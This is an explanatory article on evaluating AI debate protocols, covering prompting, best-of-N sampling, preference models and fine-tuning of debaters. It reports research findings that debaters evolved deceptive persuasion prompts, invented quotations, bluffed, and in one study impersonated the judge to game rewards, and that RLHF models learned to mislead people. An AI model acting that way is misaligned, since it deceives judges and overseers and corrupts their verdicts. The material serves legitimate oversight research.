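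Carro and colleagues found that some models benefited more than others from defending a position they believed. In sequential debates, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 had almost the same rating when each defended its own opinion. Claude's overall rating was 6.0, compared with 107.6 for o3, because Claude's performance dropped much more than o3's when each argued against its own opinion.

Part of the advantage may come from the judge's own opinions, which Carro and colleagues acknowledge influenced its verdicts. Some scenarios have an obvious answer, such as the one about whether a court judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go. In that scenario, a model arguing against its belief has to defend bribery, probably to a judge that shares the belief.

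A second experiment makes it less likely that the models put in less effort. Carro and colleagues gave GPT-5-chat pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the position that model believed and one for the position it rejected, without saying which was which. GPT-5-chat preferred the arguments for the rejected position on relevance, clarity and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). It also judged them slightly more aggressive, picking the argument for the rejected position as the one that attacked less 46.4% of the time (p = 0.0027).

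So the side that tended to lose made the arguments that looked better when judged individually. Carro and colleagues compare this with research finding that people often tell longer and more elaborate stories when they lie, but they doubt how far this applies to AI. Alternatively, a position that is harder to defend may simply require more explanation and evidence. Either way, an evaluator cannot show that the two sides are equally persuasive by grading the quality of individual arguments.

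All of these debates were between different models, so applying their results to two copies of one model is an inference. Suppose that, in self-play, arguing the correct answer adds 150 rating points and arguing the answer the model believes adds another 100. When the model believes the correct answer, the side arguing it leads by 250 points and the judge is right 81% of the time. When the model is mistaken, that lead falls to 50 points and the judge's accuracy to 57%. If the model believes the correct answer on 88% of the questions, overall accuracy is 78%, compared with 70% if belief made no difference.

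An evaluator who reports only the 78% would credit debate with eight points that come from the model's difficulty in arguing against its beliefs. That gain would be smaller on questions the model finds harder, which are often those where people most need help. The evaluator can use Carro and colleagues' method to measure the model's beliefs before the debates, then report accuracy separately for questions the model got right and wrong, as Kenton and colleagues did for open debate. The two accuracies would probably differ more for two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 than for two copies of o3.

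### Giving the debater examples

Another common way to improve a prompt is few-shot prompting, which means including examples of the task. Khan and colleagues added transcripts of complete debates to Claude 2.1's prompt and marked the winner of each. They included equal numbers of wins for correct and incorrect answers so the examples would not favour either side.

They then ran a tournament between four versions of Claude 2.1. One had no examples, one had eight, one had 32, and the fourth had no examples but submitted the best of eight drafts. Eight examples raised the rating slightly, but 32 lowered it below that of the version with none. The version that drafted eight arguments beat all the others by a wide margin.

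The transcripts did not include the stories being debated, so they could show what a winning argument sounds like but not how the winner found the right passage. These debaters' main weakness was choosing poor quotes, which may be why the examples helped so little. The result comes from a single 2023 model, and a newer one with room for several whole stories in its prompt might learn more.

### Evolving better strategies

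Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, automated the search for better prompts. They began with 35 short strategies in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. The strategies ranged from "You use logical deduction to win debates" to "You're god". Versions of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5 served as debaters and judge.

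In each of 20 generations, the strategies competed in a tournament, with every pair arguing both sides and speaking both first and second. The researchers then removed the lower-rated half of each family and had Qwen write new strategies modelled on the survivors. The exception was a control family of deliberately bad strategies, from which they removed the higher-rated half.

Excluding the control family, the evolved strategies had an average Elo rating of 544. For comparison, the researchers had a model write the same number of strategies from the original examples, without selection between generations. Those averaged 412, so the improvement did not come merely from trying more prompts.

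The winning strategies were not always ones an evaluator would want. In one run, rationality led for most of the 20 generations, but deception overtook it in the last two. The evolved deception prompts included advice to pose as the leading authority on the topic and to claim overwhelming support from experts, neither of which is evidence about what happens in a short story. Reedi and colleagues did not verify quotes with a program, and they asked the judge only which point of view seemed right, so a debater could bluff at little risk. They warn against optimising for persuasion alone because it can reward deception.

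Deceptive strategies from the dishonest debater are useful to an evaluator because they test whether the judge can resist deception. But an honest debater who uses them may replace a sound argument with an empty boast. Quote verification should therefore stay on during tuning, and someone should read the winning prompts before using them.

The same study also compared tuning by win rate with tuning by accuracy, where strategies evolved in pairs that cooperated to lead the judge to the correct answer. With the smallest model and only three training questions, the accuracy-tuned strategies did 11.7 percentage points worse on new questions than on the training questions, while those tuned by win rate did 2.3 points better. With 100 training questions, both differences were below half a point. So tuning by win rate has a clear advantage when training questions are scarce, but little when they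 are plentiful. With either method, the evaluator should test the final prompts on questions not used in tuning.

### What to count on each side

Win rates show which prompt is better, but not what is still wrong with it. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers judge some debates themselves without knowing the answers. This is how they quickly noticed repeated quotes, failures to engage with the opponent, and concessions. The evaluator can then count these problems in a larger sample, separately for the honest and dishonest sides.

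| Problem | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Refusals | Count the times a debater declines to argue for its answer or to revise its argument. |
| Concessions | Count the arguments that accept the opponent's answer, admit that the debater's own answer is wrong, or expose an error in its own reasoning. |
| Invented quotes | Count quotes of more than seven words that have no overlap with the wording of the source, which is the test that Khan and colleagues used. Partial matches may only be copying errors. |
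| Word counts | Compare the average length of each side's arguments and the number that the evaluator had to shorten or reject. |
| Unused evidence | Before reading the debates, mark the passages that best support each answer. Then count how many of them each debater quoted. |

A combined concession rate can make it easy to miss a serious imbalance between the two sides. If debaters concede in 5% of all arguments, the dishonest side may be conceding in 10% and the honest side in none. The evaluator should correct the prompt and run all the debates again. Deleting only the debates with concessions would remove the questions on which the wrong answer was hardest to defend, leaving an unfair sample.

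Counting invented quotes matters most if the judge takes verification into account. Khan and colleagues' first judge did not, since its accuracy hardly changed when they relabelled one side's verified quotes as unverified in finished debates. After they rewrote the judge's prompt, accuracy fell when they relabelled the honest side's quotes and stayed high when they relabelled the dishonest side's.

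A debater's failure to use good evidence is the hardest of these problems to spot because the transcript doesn't show what was left out. Khan and colleagues had to go back to the stories to find that the honest side's poor choice of quotes contributed to 67% of the wrong verdicts in debates. But they examined only debates that the honest side lost. To find out how often the dishonest side overlooked its best evidence, an evaluator also has to read debates that the judge decided correctly.

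## Sampling many arguments and keeping the best

Even with a good prompt, a debater can miss the best evidence in a single attempt. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt may produce a weak argument on one attempt and a strong one on the next. In best-of-N sampling, the debater writes N drafts, a preference model scores them, and only the highest-scoring draft enters the debate. The method doesn't require training or an answer key.

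### How the procedure works

In Khan and colleagues' version, each debater goes through these steps in every round.

1. The debater writes N drafts from the same prompt. The researchers raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random the wording is, from 0.4 for a single draft to 0.8 for up to 16, so that the drafts would differ more.
2. A program removes the private scratchpad, checks the quotes and rejects drafts outside the word limits. To have enough left, the researchers requested three candidates for every draft they needed, which makes 48 candidates for one best-of-16 argument.
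3. The preference model reads the transcript with one draft added. The opponent's argument for that round doesn't exist yet, so a dummy argument takes its place: "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong."
4. The preference model, which has not read the story either, must answer A or B. The draft's score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the debater's own answer.
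5. The draft with the highest score goes into the transcript, and the debater discards the rest.

In symbols, the chosen argument is

a* = argmaxᵢ log P(own answer | T, aᵢ, d),

where T is the transcript so far, aᵢ is the i-th draft and d is the dummy argument.

In one published example, the debaters disagree about whether a story's narrator admires Gorb, a man who claims to be an alien. Two draft arguments for the same answer received probabilities of 99.98% and 95.4%. Both are very high because the only opposing argument is an empty sentence.

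*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) had already used a dummy argument with debaters based on Claude 2, scoring each draft by the judge's confidence in the debater's answer. The update describes the dummy as a shortcut. A closer imitation of a real contest would generate N arguments for each side, pair each one with every opposing argument, and keep the one on each side that won most often. With 16 drafts a side, that would take 256 comparisons instead of 32 separate scores.

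Kenton and colleagues had the debater model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compare four drafts and pick the most persuasive. They had no access to the model's log probabilities, and they thought it more principled to compare the drafts with each other than with a dummy. They also expected the debater model to judge persuasiveness better than the weaker models that judged most of their debates.

| Study | Who scores the drafts | What each draft competes with | Largest N |
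|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan | The judge | A dummy argument | 16 |
| Khan and colleagues | A preference model, usually the same model as the judge | A dummy argument | 32 |
| Kenton and colleagues | The debater model | The other drafts | 4 |

None of these methods tests a draft against the reply it will face. Radhakrishnan's debates lasted one round and neither debater saw the other's argument, so the dummy did little harm there. In a longer debate, a draft can score well with the preference model but fail when the opponent quotes the next line of the story. An evaluator with spare computing power could sample several replies to each draft and keep the draft with the best worst-case result. That would be closer to Irving and colleagues' ideal of a statement that survives every possible reply.

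### What the extra drafts are worth

Suppose that the scores of a debater's drafts follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected score of the best draft is then

E[best of N] = μ + c_N σ,

where c_N depends only on the number of drafts:

| N | 1 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_N | 0 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.07 |

Going from one draft to four gains a full standard deviation. Going from 16 to 32 takes twice as much compute and gains only 0.30 standard deviations, so an evaluator should expect the improvement to level off even when the method works perfectly.

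In a debate, both sides sample. If h stands for the honest side and d for the dishonest side, the honest side's expected lead is

(μ_h − μ_d) + c_N(σ_h − σ_d).

The side with more varied drafts therefore gains more, even when both use the same N. Suppose scores are in Elo points and the honest side leads by 150 with one draft each, which corresponds to 70% accuracy. If the standard deviation of draft scores is 40 points for the honest side and 60 for the dishonest side, best-of-16 cuts the lead to about 115 points and accuracy to about 66%. Swapping the standard deviations instead increases the lead to about 185 points and accuracy to about 74%. Unequal N would add another strength gap.

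A second formula gives the chance of finding a particular argument. If each draft contains it with probability p, at least one of N independent drafts contains it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With 16 drafts, an argument that appears in 5% of attempts has a 56% chance of appearing at least once. For an argument that appears in 0.1% of attempts, the chance is only 1.6%, and the debater would need 693 drafts to have an even chance of producing it. Sampling can find an argument that the model makes occasionally, but not one that it never makes, whether because it overlooks the evidence or because it deliberately withholds the argument.

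The preference model also has to pick the decisive draft when one appears. If it does so only half the time, the 56% falls to 28%. This is a real risk when the model hasn't been shown the story, because it may give a low score to a dull quotation that settles the question.

### A tournament of twenty debaters

Khan and colleagues used their tournament of 20 debaters to test whether more persuasive debaters help the judge find the truth. The debaters were versions of GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1, Claude 1.3 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Pairing every debater with every other would have taken 190 matches, so they used the Swiss system from chess, which pairs players with similar records who have not yet met. Four rounds produced 40 matches, each on 291 questions with the sides swapped. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. The researchers then used 400 other questions to measure the judge's accuracy when debaters argued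 against copies of themselves.

Debaters earned higher ratings when arguing for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. Judge accuracy in self-play also rose with the debaters' overall ratings, even though the preference model had selected arguments only for persuasiveness, without information about which answers were correct.

The individual matches show how much sampling contributed:

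| Debater | Drafts | Win rate of the version with more drafts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 16 against 1 | 77% |
| Claude 2.1 | 4 against 1 | 60% |
| Claude 2.1 | 16 against 4 | 56% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 against 4 | 53% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 16 against 8 | 50% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 32 against 16 | 50% |

Khan and colleagues report that GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving after 16 drafts, although the direct matches suggest that most of the improvement came by eight. They raised the temperature to 1.0 for the version with 32 drafts, which may have made some of its arguments too erratic. So the tournament can't show whether 32 drafts would have helped at the lower temperature.

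The choice of model mattered more than the number of drafts. Averaged over three AI judges, GPT-3.5-Turbo with 16 drafts was still 60 points below Claude 2.1 with one draft. Sampling could close a smaller gap, since Claude 2.1 with eight drafts ranked above GPT-4-Turbo with one.

This makes the link between persuasiveness and accuracy harder to interpret. Some of it must come from differences between the models, because a better model probably also reads the story more carefully. But accuracy also rose with persuasiveness when the researchers looked only at the versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo that used best-of-N, so sampling probably contributes to the link too.

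Sampling mattered less for human judges. In Khan and colleagues' first pilot experiment, the GPT-4 debaters wrote a single draft. Human accuracy in ordinary debates stayed between 86% and 92% across that experiment and the later ones with GPT-4 models. The questions changed each time, so small differences mean little. Still, people judged well before the researchers added sampling, which suggests that the lack of sampling does not explain the disappointing results Michael and colleagues got from GPT-4 debates.

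### Why the same method makes consultancy worse

In consultancy, by contrast, judge accuracy fell as Khan and colleagues increased N. Consultants became more persuasive overall, but those defending wrong answers improved more. The researchers suggest that honesty training had left the models worse at defending wrong answers than correct ones, so the wrong side had more room to improve. Selection may also have picked out deceptive approaches that seldom appeared in a single draft.

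Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar contrast without varying N. They had GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-7B judge claims about Covid and the climate. A consultant raised the judge's accuracy when arguing for the right verdict and lowered it sharply when arguing confidently for the wrong one. Accuracy was steadier in debates, although GPT-4o was sensitive to which side spoke first.

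An evaluator who samples heavily in both protocols will therefore see debate's lead over consultancy grow, both because the debates get better and because consultants deceive more effectively. Reporting only the difference would hide how much each cause contributes.

Khan and colleagues found that the preference model's scores varied much more among the dishonest side's drafts. The formula for the honest side's lead therefore predicts that the dishonest side should gain more from best-of-N. This happened in consultancy, but in debate the truth advantage grew.

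The scoring scale may be part of the reason. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so strong drafts get similar scores even when they differ in quality. The two drafts about Gorb are less than five percentage points apart, but their odds are about 6,500 to 1 and 20 to 1. The honest side's drafts may therefore have varied more than their probabilities suggest.

Having an opponent probably matters too. A debater's opponent answers with its own best of N drafts, while a consultant's best draft goes unanswered, much like a draft that competes with a dummy. The preference model gave the dishonest side's drafts lower probabilities in later rounds, when the transcript contained the honest side's earlier arguments. This fits the idea that real opposition limits what the dishonest side can gain, though extra rounds did not make the final verdicts more accurate.

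### Criticising and rewriting a draft

Khan and colleagues also tried critique-and-refinement, in which the debater revises a draft after reading a critique of it. A critic model that has read the story writes several critiques, each with at most two points, and a preference model picks the one it estimates is most likely to get a "yes" to the question "is this helpful?" The critics originally made up to five points, but debaters tried to act on all of them and ignored the word limit.

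Revising an argument in response to critiques helped less than best-of-N, although it seems well suited to debaters that choose poor quotes, because the critic can point to a better passage that no draft contains. When GPT-4-Turbo revised its argument using the best of 16 critiques, it won only 50.4% of debates against GPT-4-Turbo with a single unrevised draft. A version that combined four drafts with eight critiques used 16 calls to the debater and critic, the same as best-of-16, but performed worse.

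The researchers infer that models are worse at writing useful critiques than at recognising good arguments. A critic based on the same model may also overlook the same passage.

### Why four drafts did not raise accuracy elsewhere

Kenton and colleagues repeated their debates with one draft instead of the best of four, and judge accuracy did not fall substantially. They also ran one-round debates between five debaters, including Gemini 1.5 Pro with one draft and with four. The four-draft version had a higher Elo rating, but judges were not significantly more accurate. The researchers call this a "mildly negative sign" for debate as a training method, because best-of-N sampling is meant to imitate the effect of training.

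Kenton and colleagues' wider Elo results were also weaker than Khan and colleagues'. All five debaters had a truth advantage, but it did not clearly grow with debater strength. Stronger debaters led to somewhat higher accuracy on tasks where the judge could not see the source text. On the other text tasks, the debaters were closer together in both rating and accuracy. The two studies' ratings are not directly comparable because Kenton and colleagues used 500 instead of 400 in the Elo formula. A 100-point lead means a 61% chance of winning on their scale, compared with 64% on the usual scale.

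One reason for the difference may be that four drafts are too few to have a visible effect. The tests used 128 questions per task. At an accuracy of 75%, the standard error for one task is nearly four percentage points, so a real gain of two or three points could easily go undetected. Pooling the tasks reduces this error, but it mixes tasks where sampling might work with others where it might not.

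The scoring model could also matter, since Gemini 1.5 Pro may have picked arguments that weaker judges did not find persuasive. But this can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy still did not rise significantly in the Elo experiment, where Gemini 1.5 Pro was both scorer and judge.

The most convincing explanation is that the judge can't see the story, so a new draft may contain a quote that gives the judge new information. In a mathematics debate, the judge already has the whole problem, and four drafts may repeat the same reasoning in different words. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo judged most accurately when debaters supplied only quotes, less accurately when they supplied quotes and arguments, and least accurately when they supplied only arguments. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the quote checker contributed more to accuracy on this dataset than the argumentation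 did. If so, best-of-N may have helped mainly by finding better quotes.

Radhakrishnan's experiment is a useful check because it used the same dataset and had the judge itself do the scoring. Debaters' Elo ratings rose with N, including after reinforcement learning, but stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate. This is only weak evidence against the hidden-evidence explanation, because the judge had much less to learn from the debaters than in Khan and colleagues' experiment, which used harder questions. In Radhakrishnan's experiment, an untrained judge that saw only the question and answers was right 67% of the time, and debate raised this to 73%. The equivalent figures in Khan and colleagues' experiment were 48% and 76%.

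Kenton and colleagues used GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, in two forms. In one, the debaters could quote from an expert's explanation that the judge could not see. In the other, nobody had the explanation. Running both forms with one draft and with 16 would directly test whether sampling works by finding evidence, because the forms differ only in the hidden evidence. If sampling raised accuracy only when the explanation was available, that would strongly support the idea.

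### Choosing the preference model

An evaluator can score drafts with the judge's own model or with a different one. Khan and colleagues compared the two by replacing GPT-4-Turbo as the preference model with GPT-4-Base, an earlier version without the usual instruction-following training. GPT-4-Turbo remained the judge. Accuracy was lower with GPT-4-Base and rose less steeply as debaters became stronger, so the researchers used the same model as judge and preference model in their main experiments. The comparison is partly confounded because GPT-4-Base also had a strong bias towards one answer position.

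Matching the two models raises accuracy, but it also optimises the arguments for one judge's preferences. Suppose that a draft's score is the sum of its quality, which any competent judge would recognise, and its appeal to one judge's quirks, and that the two are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. With 16 drafts, the winner's score is then 2.5 standard deviations of quality above the average. Half of that, 1.25, is quality that another judge would recognise. Selecting by quality alone would have gained 1.77.

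The tournament shows signs that selection favored drafts that fit the judge's quirks. Claude 2.1 with four drafts beat Claude 2.1 with 16 critiques in 57% of debates when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, but in only 48% when GPT-3.5-Turbo judged the same transcripts. GPT-4-Turbo had selected the drafts, which probably explains part of its preference for them. But quirks don't explain all of the improvement, since accuracy rose with debater strength under all three AI judges.

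Elasky and colleagues warn that AI judges' usual biases also matter when the judges read debates, but some biases harm the selection more than others. When a preference model scores drafts separately, all of a debater's drafts occupy the same position, so a constant bias towards answer A should rarely change their ranking. A bias towards length can change the ranking because the drafts differ in length. When a model compares drafts side by side, as in Kenton and colleagues' version, the evaluator should shuffle them so that their order doesn't affect the choice.

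The best choice of preference model depends on what the evaluator wants to know. To find out how badly a particular judge can be misled, it makes sense to select arguments with that judge's own model. To estimate how debate would work with other judges, the evaluator should keep at least one judge out of the selection and report its accuracy separately. Carro and colleagues recommend using several judges for the verdict, and an evaluator could also average several preference models when scoring drafts. Averaging would reduce the influence of any one model's quirks, but not of biases that all the models share.

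### Whether selection rewards style or evidence

An evaluator would like the winning draft to have the best evidence, but it may only sound the most convincing. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how far presentation alone can move human judges. They generated debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit one of four biases:

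- Anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to what one hears first.
- Verbosity bias, a preference for longer arguments.
- Fallacy oversight, the failure to notice faulty reasoning.
- Pro-jargon bias, a tendency to trust technical language.

The rewrites mostly kept the original evidence, although the verbose ones added a supporting reason. The other side's text stayed the same. There were 68 debates, four original and 64 altered, and each of 369 participants judged one.

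On average, the rewriting shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side whose argument was altered (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or the innocent suspect. The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was statistically significant alone, so the study shows that the techniques work as a group but not which ones work.

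Liu and colleagues instructed the models to use these techniques and did not test whether selection alone would produce them. But their method included a selection step similar to best-of-N. Six AI models judged each altered debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. Otherwise they generated it again. Arguments that passed this test also influenced people, so a preference model could plausibly select for a style that sways human judges too.

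Only 30% of participants correctly identified the altered side, and 11% identified the type of bias. Those who identified the side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing the manipulation may have protected them, or they may have been more careful readers.

These judges were also more vulnerable than those in Khan and colleagues' experiments. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so their overall accuracy was close to chance. Speaking order may not explain the whole gap, because each story always used the same order and two of the stories may have been easier. Judges who can't tell from the evidence who is right must rely mostly on presentation. Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for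 the others.

Khan and colleagues' results are more favourable to selection. Debaters that used best-of-N or critique-and-refinement included more verified quotes, on average, than single-draft versions of the same model. The preference model was shown which quotes were verified and was instructed to distrust the rest. In that setting, selection rewarded at least one form of evidence. However, a debater can include more genuine quotes without including the relevant ones.

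Best-of-N can only select for ways in which the drafts differ. A good preference model can pick out the only draft that contains the decisive passage, but if all 16 drafts use the same evidence, they differ only in presentation, and best-of-N selects for style. When both sides use the same N, this happens on both sides, so the effects may partly cancel. Liu and colleagues altered only one side at a time, so their results don't show how completely the effects would cancel.

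An evaluator can check what the preference model rewards by comparing each winning draft with a random draft from the same batch. The model is selecting for evidence if the winners quote more of the passages that a reader marked as important beforehand, and for style if they are only longer or contain more jargon. A stricter check is to rewrite the winning draft in plain language, keeping every quote, and score it again. A large drop in score would mean that the draft won mainly because of its wording.

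## Fine-tuning debaters to argue better

Best-of-N sampling can only choose among arguments that the model already writes occasionally. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a particular task, can make rare arguments common. An evaluator who will never train the deployed model on debate may still want to fine-tune a copy, using a judge's verdicts as rewards. The evaluator then freezes the copy and runs the evaluation debates, without training any model on their verdicts.

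The aim is to estimate the strongest case each side could make, so that the verdict, right or wrong, is less likely to be due to a weak debater.

### Imitating human debaters

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce examples. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on arguments from the 2023 human debates. The model could take in only about 4,000 tokens at once, so they truncated the stories for training and tested the tuned model on shorter articles from the magazine *Slate*. In a round-robin tournament, it was rated above the original model but below Claude 2.0. The researchers add that it could not produce compelling debates or follow complicated prompts.

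This was a hard test of imitation because some human debaters had quoted from the part of the story that was cut. In those cases the model was learning to produce quotations from text it could not see, which is close to learning to invent them.

A debater trained to copy good arguments may also learn their wording without the reasoning behind them. Khan and colleagues saw something similar when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo as a judge on 569 examples from the human debates. Training it to give only the letter of the correct answer raised its accuracy, but training it to imitate the human judges' written reasoning lowered it. Training on human examples might even weaken a 2026 model's arguments if it already argues better than the people it is copying.

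### Rewarding the arguments that win

Reinforcement learning needs no examples. The debater writes arguments, a judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The experiments in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* applied this to debaters based on Claude 2, with 1,586 questions for training and 500 for testing. One model wrote a single argument for each answer. The judge then gave each answer a logit, the raw score that a model computes before converting it to a probability, and the reward for the argument in favour of A was

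reward(A) = logit(A) − logit(B) = log [P(A) / P(B)].

The argument for B received the same number with the opposite sign. An argument that left the judge at 50% scored 0, one that brought the judge to 90% scored 2.2, and one that brought the judge to 99% scored 4.6. Radhakrishnan also tried adding a separate reward for general quality, but it was unnecessary.

Training gave gains on top of those from best-of-N, and the strongest debater combined 50 steps of training with best-of-16. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version of the model had written each one, and judged that it was learning to find better evidence and lines of argument.

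Judge accuracy rose from 73.1% to 74.7% after 25 steps and 77.7% after 50. However, the judge was also learning from the correct answers to the training questions. Each figure averages over all the debaters, trained and untrained, so the rise reflects the judge's training and is little evidence about the debaters. The judge's improvement was more than better guessing, because a second judge trained on the same questions without seeing any arguments stayed at about 67%. An evaluator who wants to measure how a particular judge performs with stronger debaters should keep that judge fixed.

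### Learning from pairs of speeches

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debaters while keeping the judge fixed. Their debater was an eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which was small even by 2024 standards. They first trained it to imitate human and GPT-4 debaters, mixing in one general instruction-following example for every two debate examples so that it would not forget how to follow instructions.

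They then used a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses to the same prompt.

1. Two copies of the model debate a question from QuALITY, with two speeches each. The researchers pick one side as the target.
2. Whenever the target speaks, it writes two alternative speeches, and the debate splits into two branches.
3. At the end of every branch, the judge gives its confidence in the target's answer.
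4. Each speech's score is the average confidence over all the branches that follow it.

Each side of a question yields one pair of opening speeches and two pairs of second speeches, so the 1,252 questions yield 7,512 pairs. The researchers ran the process twice.

Ordinary DPO records only which speech was better, so a narrow win counts as much as a crushing one. Arnesen and colleagues used the size of the difference. If the two speeches score r₁ and r₂, the model should prefer the first with probability

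σ(γ(r₁ − r₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and γ was 7. Scores of 70% and 50% give a target of 80%, while scores of 51% and 50% give only 52%. A second constant, β, limits how far the model drifts from its starting point. With their value of 0.5, and leaving aside a small extra term, training aims to multiply the odds of the better speech over the worse one by

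exp[(γ/β)(r₁ − r₂)] = exp[14(r₁ − r₂)].

For a 20-point difference in the judge's confidence, that is a factor of about 16.

They also compared this reward with the logit of the judge's confidence. Debaters trained on the logit won only 42% of debates against debaters trained on the plain confidence. One possible reason is that the logit rewards moving a judge from 99% to 99.9% slightly more than from 50% to 90%, although only the second is likely to change a verdict.

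The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts. The original version gave poorly calibrated probabilities and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy too easy to beat.

| | After imitation only | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Debater's win rate against the average version | 31% | 67% |
| Share of consultancies in which the judge sided with the consultant | 36% | about 50% |

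The fully trained debater beat the imitation-only version in 82.5% of their direct matches. Judge accuracy in self-play rose by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶) on 433 test questions, although training did not reward the debaters for being correct. Consultants also became more persuasive, but judge accuracy with consultants did not improve.

The trained debater quoted 96% more words in its speeches than the imitation-only version. The consultant seemed to quote less as training went on, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated the first. When GPT-4o, which was not used in training, judged the same models, its win rates for debaters had a 0.98 correlation with the training judge's. The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, so some of what they had learned probably worked only on the training judge. Both judges came from OpenAI, however, so this test could miss weaknesses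 they share.

The debaters apparently learned to present evidence better without learning to answer each other. Judges were just as accurate in debates with one speech per side, where no reply was possible. Accuracy was 75% when the judge instead read two consultants side by side, each arguing for a different answer without having seen the other's case, compared with 77% for debate. An evaluator who fine-tuned debaters this way would therefore get a better estimate of each side's best evidence than of its best rebuttal, at least with a model this small.

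### Training against a judge that can be swayed

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind researchers in August 2026, used competition-style mathematics problems. A solver wrote a solution without being assigned an answer, and in some conditions a critic attacked the solution. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned both roles. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was not trained and voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

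The researchers varied the number of speeches before the verdict. They also repeated the experiment with a weakened judge, which could not reason privately and had to respond in fewer than fifty words.

| Speeches | Standard judge | Weakened judge |
|---|---|---|
| One: solution | The solver learned to exploit the judge, and its accuracy peaked and then fell. | The solver exploited the judge sooner. |
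| Two: solution and critique | The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held near its peak. | The judge was much less reliable, and the critic often swayed it by bluffing. |
| Three: solution, critique and rebuttal | Early tests found no advantage over two speeches. | The judge was the most reliable of the three, and the solver was almost as accurate as with two speeches and the standard judge. |

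Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions did this by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

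Against the weakened judge, the critic routinely made up quotations or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. Even with the standard judge, it won almost every debate in early trials by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. They think debaters will learn to exploit current judges unless something restrains them.

This is encouraging for training, where the aim is a better solver, because the solver improved despite the bluffing. The bluffing matters more in evaluation, which needs a judge who can follow the debate. Bluffing is useful when the critic is the dishonest side, because it reveals which false claims the judge will believe. But when the solution is wrong, the critic is the honest side, and a critic that has learned to bluff may leave out the real error.

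Prompts could not stop the critic from conceding, but training mostly did. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did late in training, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. The drawback is that an objection no longer indicates how the critic assessed the solution.

The two sides may also learn at different speeds. In a separate experiment, the DeepMind researchers trained only the critic, using the correct answers. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well. But when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the true verdict, it improved slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were noisy. An honest debater that knows the answer may therefore need much longer to learn to convey it than a dishonest one needs to learn to bluff. After a short training run, the evaluator could wrongly conclude that the truth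 is hard to defend, when the honest debater just needs more training.

Trained models can mislead people too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that models trained for approval on QuALITY questions and programming tasks, without debate, became better at convincing people that wrong outputs were right. Evaluators can use the paper's method of measuring how often people accept wrong outputs. It includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the model's accuracy cannot distort the result.

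An evaluator can check for this kind of problem before paying for a training run. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection as a stand-in for training, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its main debater. On programming problems, selecting the solutions that a weak judge rated highest raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of correct solutions. Adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the critic's most damaging critique instead of a random one made no detectable difference.

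The DeepMind team, by contrast, concluded that the critic must train alongside the solver, because in its early tests an untrained critic did no better than no critic. Arcadia Alignment selected from the equivalent of at most 20 solutions, which is far less optimization pressure than a full training run. It accepts that a better critic might matter once the solver has learned to beat an ordinary one. Its method is also not especially cheap, since the debaters' speeches cost about $500 per question with a rebuttal included.

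### Whether the tuned copy still represents the model

When an evaluator fine-tunes a copy of a model to argue better, the arguments come from that copy and not from the model that people use. Fine-tuning may have brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), a theoretical paper on what models learn from fine-tuning, treats this distinction as essential for evaluating capabilities.

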